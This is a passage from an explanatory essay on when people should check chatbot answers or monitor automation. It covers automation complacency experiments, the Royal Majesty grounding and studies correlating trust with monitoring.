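Suppose a second seller is only 95 per cent confident in the chatbot but is sending a parcel worth £60. His expected gain from checking is 0.05 × 0.8 × £60, or £2.40, so he should not check. A researcher who surveyed both sellers would find that only the one who trusts the chatbot more checks it. Yet both follow the same rule, and for each of them more trust would make a check less worthwhile.

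Even when everyone faces the same stakes, the effect of trust may not show up. If every parcel is worth £500, sellers who are 90, 95 and 98 per cent confident should all check. A survey could record a wide range of trust and find no difference in checking, because nobody's confidence has passed the threshold of 99.25 per cent. To see an effect, researchers need stakes and checking costs that put some participants above the threshold and others below it. A five-point scale makes this harder, because people who are 98 and 99.5 per cent confident would probably both tick the highest box.

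The cost of checking can have just as much effect on whether a check is worthwhile. If the chatbot's answer linked to the relevant sentence of the courier's rules, a check might cost 50p. The seller who is 98 per cent confident should then check the £100 parcel as well, since £1.60 is more than 50p.

People can also ignore an answer altogether, as some of those in Yun and Bickmore's survey may have done. Suppose the cheaper service would save the seller £20, and if she doesn't believe the chatbot she can simply pay for the dearer one. If she is very doubtful, checking is no longer worth the trouble either, because she would probably end up paying for the dearer service anyway. With the same £3 check that finds four errors in five, her best choice depends on p as follows:

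| Value of the parcel | Use the answer unchecked | Check it first | Ignore it and pay for the dearer service |
|---|---|---|---|
| £500 | p below 0.75% | 0.75% to 14.2% | above 14.2% |
| £250 | p below 1.5% | 1.5% to 24.3% | above 24.3% |
| £100 | p below 3.75% | 3.75% to 42.5% | above 42.5% |

People with middling trust should therefore check the most. A study of fairly confident people would find that checking falls as trust rises, while a study of mostly doubtful people would find that checking rises with trust. Across the whole range of trust, the linear correlation could be close to zero even if everyone followed the rule exactly.

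A check can also do harm. Patton points out that people and automation together are often less accurate than the automation alone, because people overrule it when it is right. The seller might misread the courier's rules and pay £20 extra for nothing. If she did this with a quarter of the right answers, it would cost her an average of £4.90 per check (0.98 × 0.25 × £20). That is nearly all of the £5 she would otherwise gain from checking on a £500 parcel (the £8 gain minus the £3 cost). People who know little about a subject are probably more likely to make this mistake, so they may gain less from checking than an expert, even though they feel less sure of the answer.

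### How often to look at a system that keeps running

A chatbot user decides whether to check a fixed answer, but the supervisor of a pump controller or an autopilot has to decide how often to check, because the system keeps running and may fail at any moment.

Suppose a controller fails about once every 100 hours, each hour that a failure goes unnoticed costs £200, and each look costs £1 in lost attention to other work. A supervisor who looks every T hours spends £1 ÷ T an hour on looking. On average, a failure begins halfway between two looks and goes unnoticed for T ÷ 2 hours, so the average loss from failures is £T an hour. The total cost is lowest when the supervisor looks once an hour, at £2 an hour, and rises to £2.50 an hour with a look every half hour or every two hours.

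If failures happen at a rate of r per hour, each hour a failure goes unnoticed costs k, and each look costs c, the best interval between looks is the square root of 2c ÷ (r × k). If a controller became four times as reliable, its supervisor should look half as often, and if it became a hundred times as reliable, a tenth as often. So a supervisor with perfectly calibrated trust should monitor a more reliable machine less, but by a smaller factor than the rise in reliability.

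When d is low, looking up a single answer is less worthwhile, but it can make sense for a supervisor to look more often, because a later look can catch a failure that an earlier one missed. In the example, if each look catches an existing failure only half the time, the best interval between looks drops from an hour to about 35 minutes.

The engineer Thomas Sheridan worked on a more general form of this problem, in which a supervisor resets the controls after each look, using the best information available, and must decide how long to wait before looking again. In a conference paper in NASA's archive, Sheridan and Rouse compared people's behavior with the best possible strategy in a related task. Participants predicted a randomly varying signal and chose how far ahead to predict. They tended to avoid long intervals even when those were the best choice.

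Sheridan and Rouse also worked out the task conditions under which each person's behaviour would have been closest to the best strategy. It helps to think about checking in the same way. Someone who looks up far more answers than seems necessary may be sensibly weighing the effort of checking against the harm from mistakes, but overestimating how often the chatbot is wrong. They could equally know its exact error rate and dread mistakes more than a researcher would expect.

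Moray used the term "eutactic" for monitoring that balances the effort of looking against the probability of failure in this way. An operator who monitors like this will miss some failures, because catching every one would take more attention than it is worth. So Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to researchers calling operators complacent without working out how often the operators should have looked.

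How often a check is worth making may depend less on the system's reliability than one would expect. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes a flight simulation in which people did several tasks at once, one of them automated. The best strategy for dividing their attention was the same however reliable the automation was. That can't be true of every system, since nobody would need to watch a machine that never failed. But in that simulation, participants who knew exactly how reliable the automation was, and trusted it accordingly, would still have been right to look at it equally often at every level of reliability.

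### What people would need to know

One objection to the rule is that hardly anyone knows p. The online seller's decision depended on whether the chatbot is wrong 2 per cent of the time or less than 0.75 per cent, and she can't easily learn which from experience. If the true figure is 2 per cent and she checks 100 answers, catching four errors in five as before, there is about a one in five chance that she will find no errors.

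She will learn even less if she doesn't check. In Gao and Lee's model, operators update their belief about a machine's ability only when they can see how it is performing. Otherwise, the belief drifts back to its starting point. Gao and Lee had in mind machines like a photocopier's automatic sorter, whose performance people can see only while they use it. Using a chatbot often doesn't show how well it is performing, because a wrong date in a report may never be noticed. A check therefore also helps the user judge how much to check in future. The simple rule leaves out this benefit, so it recommends too little checking to someone who has just started using a system.

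The errors people do notice may also mislead them. Lee and See report that a machine's worst behaviour affects trust especially strongly, and that a small fault with unpredictable results can lower trust more than a large but constant one. Someone who remembers one absurd answer may overestimate p for years. But a person can sensibly rely on a machine with a known fault, because they know what to correct for.

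People may be no better at estimating d. Lee and See describe an experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system whose performance was based on their own and exactly as good. People with that kind of confidence will probably overestimate how many errors they would spot by reading an answer through.

A more serious difficulty is that p differs between questions put to the same chatbot. Suppose the chatbot is wrong 2 per cent of the time on average. Seven questions in eight are easy, and it gets 0.5 per cent of them wrong. The eighth is hard, perhaps about a rule that changed recently, and it gets 12.5 per cent of such questions wrong. With £500 at risk, a check is worth £2 on an easy question and £50 on a hard one. A seller who goes by the average will check all eight, and one who can tell them apart will check only the hard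 one. With £100 at risk, the seller who goes by the average won't check any of them, although a check on the hard question would be worth £10.

Those two sellers could report the same general trust, and both would be well calibrated overall, but they differ in functional specificity. Researchers who want to know whether people follow the rule therefore need to ask them how confident they are in each answer.

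Lee and See also doubt that people make calculations like these. They accept that treating trust as a matter of expected gains and losses helps in working out how much people *should* trust a machine. But they think it overstates people's ability to calculate and understates the influence of emotion, and they cite research in which experts seldom compared all their options before deciding. The rule is better understood as a standard to compare people with than as a description of how they decide.

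Even by that standard, it can be sensible not to work out whether each check is worth making. With £500 at risk on each question, a seller who checks all eight answers gains an average of £5 per question after paying for the checks. If she checks only the answer to the hard question, she gains about £5.88, or 88p more. But if she spends two minutes deciding whether each question is hard, that time costs her £1 a question. She would then do slightly better to check every answer without first asking whether she trusts it.

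## Why do pilots and plant operators monitor reliable automation less?

Operators can reasonably check a reliable machine less often than an unreliable one, but aviation researchers began studying monitoring because some pilots seemed to do far too little of it. They call this automation complacency, which means monitoring an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes warrant.

In the best-known experiment on complacency, people missed faults mainly when they had other tasks to do. Those with a fairly poor automatic system missed about as large a share of its failures as those with a better one. Both findings count against the obvious explanation that these pilots trusted the automation too much.

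### From incident reports to the laboratory

"Complacency" was a code for sorting incident reports before anyone studied it in a laboratory. The coding manual for NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects reports of things that nearly went wrong in flight, defined it as self-satisfaction that may lead to "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". A review by MITRE (2021), a non-profit that does research for the US government, also cites Ropelewski, who blames complacency on pilots relying too much on automation and being overconfident in it.

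NASA's definition of complacency combines a mood, a belief and a failure to watch. Someone classifying an incident report can usually tell only that the crew missed something, and has to guess at the rest. So "complacency" can seem to explain almost any missed fault, even when nobody knows how often the crew looked at their instruments or what they thought of them.

In the early 1990s Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, psychologists at the Catholic University of America, tried to produce complacency in two experiments. They had 40 people fly a simple simulation on a PC for four half-hour sessions, and reported the results in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described the first experiment, which had 24 participants.

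Each of the 24 participants had three tasks on one screen. They used a joystick to keep a moving target in the centre of a window, and they switched pumps on and off to keep the right amount of fuel in two tanks. The third task was to watch four gauges, and a computer did most of that for them.

Sixteen times in each ten-minute block, the pointer on one of the gauges shifted away from the middle. The computer usually detected the fault, turned on a red warning light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the computer failed to detect it, the participant had ten seconds to spot the shifted pointer and press a key before the fault cleared by itself.

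For some participants, the computer's reliability stayed constant. For half of this group, it caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block (87.5 per cent), and for the other half it caught 9 of the 16 (56.25 per cent). For the remaining participants, reliability alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. On average, the computer caught about 72 per cent of the faults in both the constant and varying conditions.

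In the first ten minutes, the two conditions did not differ significantly. In each of the remaining eleven blocks, people with varying automation caught significantly more of the faults the computer missed. Their detection rate passed 80 per cent after the fourth block, while the rate for people with constant automation stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off. People who had worked with constant automation then caught more faults than before, but still fewer than people who had worked with varying automation.

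Before the task, the experimenters told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel because the computer would handle the gauges. They also said that the computer was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch whatever it missed. The instruction to focus elsewhere may have lowered everyone's detection rate, but it can't explain why people with constant automation did worse, since everyone got the same instructions.

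### Did these people trust the computer too much?

Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference in the share of computer failures caught by people whose computer missed seven faults in every block and people whose computer missed only two. They called this somewhat surprising. If people watch a machine less because they trust it, the group with the less reliable computer should have caught a larger share.

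The participants may not have realised how poor the computer was, though. A fault that nobody noticed cleared itself after ten seconds, and participants got feedback only when they responded correctly. Someone busy with the fuel pumps could miss most of the computer's failures and still think well of it. So people with the worse computer may have trusted it about as much as the others trusted theirs.

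The second experiment is harder to explain by trust alone. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that people whose only task was watching the gauges detected failures very efficiently, whether the computer's reliability was constant or varied. These people had as much reason to trust the computer as those in the first experiment, yet they kept watching it.

Trust could still have played a part in the first experiment. People with nothing else to do lose nothing by watching the gauges, so they may watch even if they trust the computer a great deal. When they also have a joystick and fuel pumps to attend to, each look at the gauges takes time from those tasks, and trust may affect whether they think the look is worthwhile. So the comparison shows that trusting a computer is not enough to make people stop watching it, but it can't rule out that trust makes them quicker to stop when they are busy.

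Parasuraman and colleagues had expected constancy to matter, drawing on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people can form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it and keep that view while the device behaves the same way. If the automation kept changing, people would not settle on such a view. Holding a fixed view in this way resembles Nguyen's unquestioning trust more than a belief that the computer is reliable, because the person has stopped considering how reliable it is.

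### Trust and monitoring in a simulated dairy

Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray's *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996) reports two experiments in which people ran a simulated milk pasteurisation plant with automatic controls that they could override. The operators rated their trust in the automation, and the experimenters compared these ratings with how much the operators used and monitored it.

The operators' trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence significantly lowered their trust, even when the plant as a whole ran just as well. Operators who distrusted one function of an automatic component also came to distrust another function of the same component, but not separate components.

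Operators used automation they trusted and preferred to do the work by hand when they distrusted it. The more they trusted the automation, the less they monitored it, as researchers had long assumed.

This result still doesn't show that trust reduced the monitoring. Muir and Moray varied how well the automation worked, and an operator who sees a pump malfunctioning has reason to watch it as well as to distrust it. Operators who took over by hand would also have needed the readings, as in Lee's experiment with a similar plant.

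FORRT's online catalogue of replications lists one attempt, by Lee and colleagues in 2021, to repeat the work in *Trust in automation. Part II*. It classes the attempt as failed because the patterns in the data did not match the original ones. This is a reason for caution about the plant experiments in general, but the attempt seems to have been mainly about how trust develops as people get used to a machine, so it is not much evidence on whether trusting operators monitor less.

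The flight simulation and the dairy may differ because operators in the dairy could notice the automation performing badly and respond to it. In the flight simulation, people could find out that the computer had missed something only if they were already looking at the gauges. A machine's real reliability can affect how closely operators monitor it only if they notice some of its failures.

### How attention can shift without a judgement about the machine

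Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) brings together research on complacency and automation bias. Automation bias means following an automated recommendation, or failing to act because none came, instead of seeking and weighing other evidence. It leads to omission errors, in which a person overlooks a problem because the system gave no warning, and commission errors, in which a person does something wrong because the system advised it.

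Parasuraman and Manzey argue that complacency and automation bias overlap because both depend on how people divide their attention. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. In the flight simulation, the target drifted off whenever a participant neglected the joystick, while the gauges usually needed no intervention. People who shifted their attention to the joystick benefited immediately and seldom noticed a downside.

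Pilots and plant operators could monitor reliable automation less without deciding that it is trustworthy. Similarly, someone frying onions looks at the pan more than at the oven, and may have no opinion about the oven's thermostat.

In another experiment in the 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues, automation had both a benefit and a drawback. A computer took over one of the same three tasks for ten minutes at a time. People got better at tracking the target when the computer handled the gauges or the fuel, and better at watching the gauges when it handled the tracking or the fuel.

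Meanwhile, the computer made occasional small errors in the task it had taken over, and the researchers asked people afterwards how many they had noticed. People reported 50 per cent of the errors in tracking, 40 per cent in watching the gauges and 25 per cent in managing the fuel. With six people per task, the differences between the tasks mean little. Everyone could ignore the automated task to some extent, which is presumably why they did better on the other tasks. An operator who watched the automation as closely as when doing the task by hand would gain little from it.

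Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency among experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. This is easier to explain if complacency comes from how people divide their attention than if it is a beginner's mistaken belief. Practice would correct the belief only if people noticed the automation's failures, and people whose attention is elsewhere tend to miss them.

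Trust can still influence how much attention a person takes away from the machine, and so can the person's general readiness to let automation work on its own. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, treat this readiness as similar to trust but distinct from it. But on the attention account, low monitoring is not by itself evidence of high trust.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

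At about 10.25 pm on 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island while sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard. It was about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the accident and published its findings in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

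The ship's autopilot steered by positions from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its speed and compass heading. This method does not account for drift, and the wind and sea were slowly pushing the ship west.

When the receiver changed mode, it chirped for one second in total. From then on it displayed the letters SOL and DR, for an invalid satellite solution and dead reckoning, on a screen three inches high. The autopilot's designers had not programmed it to detect the change, so it kept steering by the dead-reckoning estimates as though they were satellite positions.

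The officer on watch checked the ship's position every hour, on the master's orders, by reading the coordinates from the GPS receiver and marking them on a paper chart. But the autopilot was using the same coordinates, so the chart agreed with the map on the radar screen however far the ship had drifted. The watch officers all knew what SOL and DR meant, but they all testified that they had not seen the letters, which were on the same small display as the coordinates they were copying.

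They also had an alarm that was supposed to warn them of bad position data by sounding if the GPS position and the autopilot's own dead reckoning differed by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, with the same compass and speed readings, the two positions were almost identical and the alarm stayed silent.

On earlier voyages the alarm had sounded when the satellite data were poor. The NTSB thought this had taught the officers to wait for the alarm and stop looking for the letters on the receiver. That would make the accident an omission error, since the officers took the alarm's silence to mean nothing was wrong.

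The ship also had a Loran-C receiver, which calculates a position using radio signals from stations on land. Investigators found no sign that it was faulty, and comparing its position with the GPS position would have revealed the error. The second officer, who was on watch when the ship grounded, said he regarded the Loran-C as a backup in case the GPS failed and did not use it to check the GPS.

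The chief officer, who had the previous watch, testified that he compared the two receivers at 5 pm and 6 pm and that their positions were about a mile apart. That is hard to believe, because if the ship drifted at a steady rate, it was already about 14 miles off course by 5 pm. The NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking the receivers. As in the chatbot surveys, what people say they checked may differ from what they actually checked.

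At about 6.45 pm the chief officer saw an object on the radar where he expected the buoy that marks the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. The glare of the setting sun kept him from seeing it directly, but he accepted it as the right buoy because the GPS showed the ship on course. The object was probably a different buoy, about 17 miles to the west, that marked a wreck.

The second officer took over the watch at 8 pm. Shortly after 8.30 pm, lookouts reported red lights that turned out to be on Nantucket. He acknowledged the report but did not act on it. He never saw the next buoy, but when the master telephoned at about 9.45 pm to ask about it, he said he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track", and that perhaps the radar had failed to pick up the buoy. A few minutes before the ship grounded, a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead, and he did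 not act on that report either.

Trust explains much of this. The officers' testimony suggested that they thought the GPS was better than the ship's other position instruments. The NTSB suggested that after the GPS had worked reliably for three and a half years, the officers may have believed they no longer needed a second source. When the second officer failed to find the buoy, he doubted the radar rather than the GPS.

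Competing tasks explain less here. The sea was calm, visibility was at least ten miles and the autopilot was steering, so the officers had no tasks like the joystick and fuel pumps to keep them busy. The autopilot's manufacturer had warned in its manual that operators might fail to monitor the system because they had little to do.

The finding that people watch gauges well when they have no other task may hold only when failures are frequent. It comes from half-hour sessions with several failures to catch in each. The ship's officers stood four-hour watches with a system that had worked well for years, so spare attention may not have been enough to keep them watching.

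### When does a missed failure show complacency?

Moray and Inagaki object that researchers call operators complacent without working out how often they should have looked. The objection applies to much of this research. How often operators should have looked, or even how often they did, can't be worked out from a count of missed failures.

In the flight simulation, each failure was visible for ten seconds, so a participant who wanted to catch all of them had to look at the gauges about every ten seconds, or 60 times in a ten-minute block. With the more reliable computer, that participant would catch two failures in those 60 looks. Someone who looked every 20 seconds would look 30 times and catch one failure on average. Whether that person was complacent depends on whether catching one more failure was worth another 30 interruptions to the tasks the experimenters had told them to focus on.

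The 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues partly answers the objection. People whose automation varied in reliability caught far more failures than people whose automation had constant reliability, and the two groups did not perform significantly differently on the other two tasks. If watching more closely did not measurably hurt performance on those tasks, the constant-reliability group probably should have done it. However, the experiment had only 24 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect.

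In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency*, Bagheri and Jamieson tried to calculate the best strategy directly. Their model scored how efficiently people divided their attention in a simulation like this one, and they applied it to data from earlier research. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently. But they became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should get worse as people grow used to a machine. Bagheri and Jamieson took this as evidence that complacency did not cause the poor monitoring. The participants may have been slow to learn how to share their attention between the tasks.

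In Muir and Moray's experiments, operators monitored automation less when they trusted it. But the automation they trusted usually worked, so they may have been monitoring it as much as they should have.

A 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey comes closer. Its 24 participants ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system while a computer aid diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. Participants had to call up the system's readings to see them, so the researchers could record which readings each person opened before accepting a diagnosis and compare them with those needed to confirm it.

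Participants generally opened too few of the readings they needed to check the aid's diagnoses. The aid gave a wrong diagnosis at one point, and some participants followed it, which is a commission error. They tended to be the ones who had checked least, although others who had skipped some of the readings still avoided the error.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey also tested whether experiencing failures of the aid during training would lead people to check it more. Participants who had experienced failures checked significantly more of what they needed to than those who had not, but still not all of it.

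The benefit of such training seems to be narrow. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained another 24 people on a similar system. During training, some experienced the aid failing to raise an alarm, while the others only heard that it might fail. The first group later watched more carefully for missed alarms and made fewer omission errors. But they did not check the aid's diagnoses any more than the others did, and they were no less prone to commission errors.

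This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that checking follows trust in the system as a whole. Muir and Moray found that distrust spread from one function of a component to another. If distrust had spread in the same way from the aid's alarms to its diagnoses, and distrust makes people check, they should have checked the diagnoses more as well. Perhaps their distrust stayed specific to the alarms, or perhaps they had learned to look out for one sort of failure without changing their opinion of the aid. The two teams used different simulations, so distinguishing between these explanations would take an experiment that measured trust in each function.

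The Royal Majesty's second officer had no such training. He learned the navigation system by reading the manuals, watching other officers and using the equipment under their supervision. The NTSB noted in its *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the cruise line that he had learned in routine conditions and so probably had very little experience of malfunctions. The manufacturer offered classroom and simulator training, but the ship's owner had not bought any.

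Moray and Inagaki could still object to the standard that Bahner, Hüper and Manzey used. It counts all the readings a person needs to be certain of a diagnosis, and some of those may not be worth opening. If a diagnosis takes six readings to confirm and the aid is hardly ever wrong, someone with other work to do might sensibly stop after four. The experiment shows that people verified the diagnoses incompletely, but they were complacent only if the readings they skipped were worth opening.

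On the Royal Majesty, comparing the GPS with the Loran-C would clearly have been worth the effort. If each comparison took one minute and the ship had approached Boston every week for the three and a half years the system had been working, one comparison per approach would have taken about three hours. Even if 20 other instruments had needed a similar check, the total would have been only about 60 hours, compared with a loss of $7 million. By Moray and Inagaki's standard the officers did monitor too little, because although they looked at the GPS often enough, they hardly ever looked at anything that could have shown it was wrong.

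### What carries over to chatbot answers

A chatbot's answer does not disappear after ten seconds, so a user who is busy when it arrives can check it later. Competing tasks should therefore matter less than they did in the flight simulation, though they can still matter when someone is working to a deadline. A person who has to send a report by five o'clock may leave a figure unchecked because the rest of the report needs the time, so the unchecked figure is weak evidence of how much they trust the chatbot.

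The spacecraft experiments are the closest to using a chatbot because the aid offered a particular conclusion and people could look at the evidence before accepting it. However, participants had all the readings they needed in the simulation, while chatbot users often have to find a source and judge its quality. Chatbot users may well skip a check because they can't find a source, but difficulty finding the readings was probably not why participants skipped them.

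Chatbot users can make commission errors by acting on wrong answers, and omission errors by overlooking problems the chatbot doesn't mention. For example, someone might ask a chatbot to list the unusual clauses in a lease and assume that every clause it left out is standard. If it missed one, the user has no statement to look up and can find the omission only by reading the lease.

Trust can stay high in both settings because nobody notices the errors. So a user who rarely checks a chatbot's answers may trust it partly because they check so little.

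The officers' hourly marks on the chart resemble asking the same chatbot again, which about one in five of F-Secure's respondents said they do. Both are regular checks that may be unable to reveal an error because they rely on the source that produced it. Comparing two chatbots, the most common method among CNTI's interviewees, is better only to the extent that the two make different mistakes. The ship's alarm also compared two systems, and it stayed silent because both used the same compass and speed readings.

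The research on monitoring applies more directly when a user gives an AI system a long task and does something else while it works. Like the people in the flight simulation, the user then has to decide when and how closely to check the system while doing other tasks. An early mistake may also affect everything the system does afterwards, and the error may keep growing while nobody compares the work with an independent source, as happened on the Royal Majesty.

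## How closely do trust and monitoring go together in automation experiments?

In Muir and Moray's simulated dairy, operators who trusted the automation more monitored it less. Patton collected the correlations that other researchers had published between people's trust ratings and their behaviour. Trust predicted poorly whether people relied on automation. It predicted somewhat better how often they looked at it, but the monitoring result comes from only 41 people.

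### Trust and reliance

A correlation, written r, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line across a group of people. It is 1 if they fit a rising line exactly, −1 if they fit a falling line exactly, and 0 if they have no straight-line relationship. Patton's table lists 25 correlations between trust and reliance from ten papers, and they average .15.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of "variance explained", which here is about 2 per cent. Variance measures how much people differ, in this case in how much they rely on the automation. Using people's trust ratings to guess their reliance would make the squared errors only about 2 per cent smaller than guessing the group's average every time. If both measures follow a bell curve, the more trusting of two randomly chosen people would rely more on the automation about 55 times in 100, compared with 50 if trust and reliance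 were unrelated.

Trust can statistically explain reliance without causing it. Patton cites Sheridan's 1989 suggestion that people come to trust the things they depend on because they want to be able to trust them, in which case reliance would be raising trust.

The 25 correlations range from −.23 to .71, but both extremes come from small groups. The .71 comes from six people, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from slightly negative to nearly perfect. In the largest group, of 360 people, trust correlated at .30 with following an aid that did less of the work and at .09 with following one that did more.

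Patton calls .15 a weighted average, but it is the unweighted mean of the 25 correlations. Weighting them by number of participants gives about .165, and the chapter's later discussion gives .13. The differences hardly matter, because trust explains less than 3 per cent of the variance in monitoring on any of these figures.

In the later journal version of the review, *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) call the average correlation across people "quite low". *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) summarises the same review as finding no significant correlation. This wording is stronger, but a correlation can fail to reach significance without being zero.

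The correlation may be low partly because everyone in a typical experiment uses the same automation. Their trust ratings then differ largely because of temperament, or because one person gives a 7 out of 10 where another with the same level of trust gives a 5. If half of them had used an excellent system and half a terrible one, the correlation would probably have been higher.

Another reason is that one overall rating can't predict how people will treat each recommendation. Pharmer and colleagues had 72 students steer a simulated ship away from collisions, with an aid that recommended the right turn about seven times in eight. The correlation between trust and following the aid was .45, one of the highest in Patton's table, but trust still left nearly 80 per cent of the variance in following the aid unexplained.

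The students followed the aid 82 per cent of the time when it correctly recommended a right turn, but only 61 per cent of the time when it correctly recommended a left turn, apparently because the navigation rules they had just learned favoured turning right. Their general trust in the aid can't explain this gap, because the same aid gave both kinds of advice.

### Trust and glances

Patton reports an average correlation of −.31 between trust and monitoring, so people who trusted the automation more tended to look at it less. Trust explains just under 10 per cent of the variance in monitoring. In about 60 of every 100 pairs of people, the more trusting person would look less often.

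This average combines only three correlations. One, −.41, comes from six of Muir and Moray's operators. *Keep your scanners peeled* (Hergeth, Lorenz and colleagues, 2016) reports the other two, −.25 and −.27, both from the same 35 people in a driving simulator. The car drove itself while the participants did a separate, visually demanding task. An eye tracker recorded how often they looked up to monitor the automation, and the researchers compared this with the participants' reported trust.

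The correlations of −.25 for dispositional trust and −.27 for situational trust come from the same drivers, so they are not independent results. With 35 people, a correlation of this size is compatible with a true value from about −.55 to +.08. With six people and a correlation of −.41, the range is −.92 to +.60. The evidence in Patton's table therefore favours a negative relationship, but it can't establish the size and doesn't quite rule out a weak positive one.

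Later work supports the negative relationship between trust and monitoring, but only for one kind of trust. In *Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention Allocation*, Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023) combined three experiments in which automation handled a system-monitoring task. They separated trust in the automation's performance (how well it does the job) from trust in its process (how it works) and its purpose (what its designers meant it to do). People who trusted its performance more looked at the automated task less often, but trust in its process or purpose had no such relationship.

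We would expect this if people monitor automation because they think it may fail. Someone can believe that the designers meant well and still know little about how often the system goes wrong. So a questionnaire that mixes the three kinds of trust could make the relationship between trust and monitoring look weaker than it is.

Patton cites a review that found over 30 ways of measuring trust. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) compared two established questionnaires in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* and concluded that they measure different things. An average over studies that used different questionnaires may therefore combine different relationships between trust and monitoring.

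Trust in performance also seems to be related to the order in which people look at things. In *Gaze transition entropy and automation trust in a multitasking workspace*, Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2026) reanalysed data collected by Sato and colleagues. They found that people who trusted the automation's performance more moved their eyes between parts of the screen less predictably. Perhaps people with less trust kept returning to the automated gauges, which would make their eye movements easier to predict. Because the data were not new, this result does not independently confirm that people who trust the automation more look at it less.

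Higher trust can also go with more looking, depending on where people look. In *Investigating shifts in driver attention and trust* (2025), drivers with higher trust looked longer and more often at displays inside the vehicle. They also turned to these displays sooner, especially to a tablet. A driver absorbed in a tablet is not monitoring the car, so a researcher who counted looks at all the displays together could mistakenly conclude that trust increases monitoring.

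Patton suggests that researchers could use eye movements to measure trust, as do Hergeth and colleagues. A car maker could then measure trust without repeatedly interrupting drivers with questions. But this measure has the same drawback as using reliance to measure trust, since trusting people would then monitor less by definition. It would also be inaccurate if trust explains only about a tenth of the variation in how often people look.

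People may also look away because they are busy. Patton describes an experiment by Zhang and Yang in which people spent less time looking at the automated task when their workload rose, although their trust stayed the same. In another, by Karpinsky and colleagues, people with a higher workload spent less time looking at the automated task even though they trusted it less. A researcher who inferred trust from eye movements in that experiment would have wrongly concluded that trust had risen.

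### Opening further information

Looking up a chatbot's answer usually takes far more effort than a glance, and this difference could make trust matter either more or less. Glancing is so easy that even someone who trusts a system a great deal has reason to do it now and then, so trust would mainly affect how often they glance. A lookup takes long enough that trust may determine whether a person does one at all. But because of the extra effort, other factors could also determine this, such as a deadline or not knowing where to look. We therefore can't infer from results about glances how strongly trust is related to lookups.

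Patton made this distinction to explain why the average of −.31 leaves out one study. Including it weakens the average to −.14, because the table wrongly lists the study's correlation of +.35 as one between trust and "peeking" at extra information. That would mean that people who trusted the automation more looked things up more often.

In *Decision support aids with anthropomorphic characteristics influence trust and performance* (2012), Pak, Fink and colleagues asked 90 people to imagine that they had just learned they had diabetes. Half were students and half were aged 64 to 83. They answered 30 questions about managing the condition, and 60 of the participants had a smartphone app that suggested an answer to each question. The app was correct on 20 of the 30 questions.

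The people with the app could agree with its suggestion, disagree, or look at the other possible answers first. Looking carried a 30-second penalty, which the researchers meant to represent the time it takes to double-check something or ask someone. Younger participants had two minutes for each question and older ones had four. Both groups earned more points for answering correctly and quickly.

The researchers then gave each response a score:

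| What the person did | Score |
|---|---|
| Disagreed without peeking | 1 |
| Peeked, then disagreed | 2 |
| Peeked, then agreed | 3 |
| Agreed without peeking | 4 |

The .35 correlation is between this score and people's trust ratings, so people who trusted the app more tended to have higher scores. But a high score can come from peeking a lot or from not peeking at all. For example, someone who never peeks, agrees with 20 suggestions and disagrees with 10 has an average score of 3, and so does someone who peeks at all 30 questions and then agrees every time.

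The score mostly measures agreement with the app, so the study belongs with Patton's correlations for reliance. Adding it there leaves their average at .15. Testing whether people who trusted the app more also peeked more would require a separate comparison of each person's trust with the number of times they peeked.

Even a count of peeks would have missed some of the checking. People who clicked "disagree" saw the other answers without the 30-second penalty, and they could still choose the app's suggestion. Someone who was unsure could therefore disagree just to see all the options, and the score would count this as a complete lack of trust.

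Peeking also didn't show which answer was right. Everything people needed was in the description of the situation on the same screen, and the most useful check was to read it carefully. Pak and colleagues compare peeking to asking a friend or doctor about other options. Peeking is more like asking a second chatbot than opening a source.

The experiment showed that behaviour can change without a change in reported trust. Some people used an app with a picture of gears, and others used one with a picture of a smiling doctor. Older people trusted the two versions about equally, with average ratings of 5.20 for the gears and 5.12 for the doctor on a seven-point scale. But both older and younger people had higher behaviour scores with the doctor, meaning they went along with the app more readily.

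### Differences between people and changes within a person

Nearly all these correlations compare different people, so they can't show what happens when one person's trust changes. In the example of the two online sellers, the one who trusted the chatbot more was also the one with reason to check, because she had more to lose. But trusting it more would have made checking less worthwhile for each of them.

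Researchers can get closer to the effect of a change by varying the automation's reliability. In the experiments that Patton and Wickens reviewed, higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised reliance. Patton's earlier chapter found only that both tended to rise with reliability, because too few studies reported the figures needed to compare the two.

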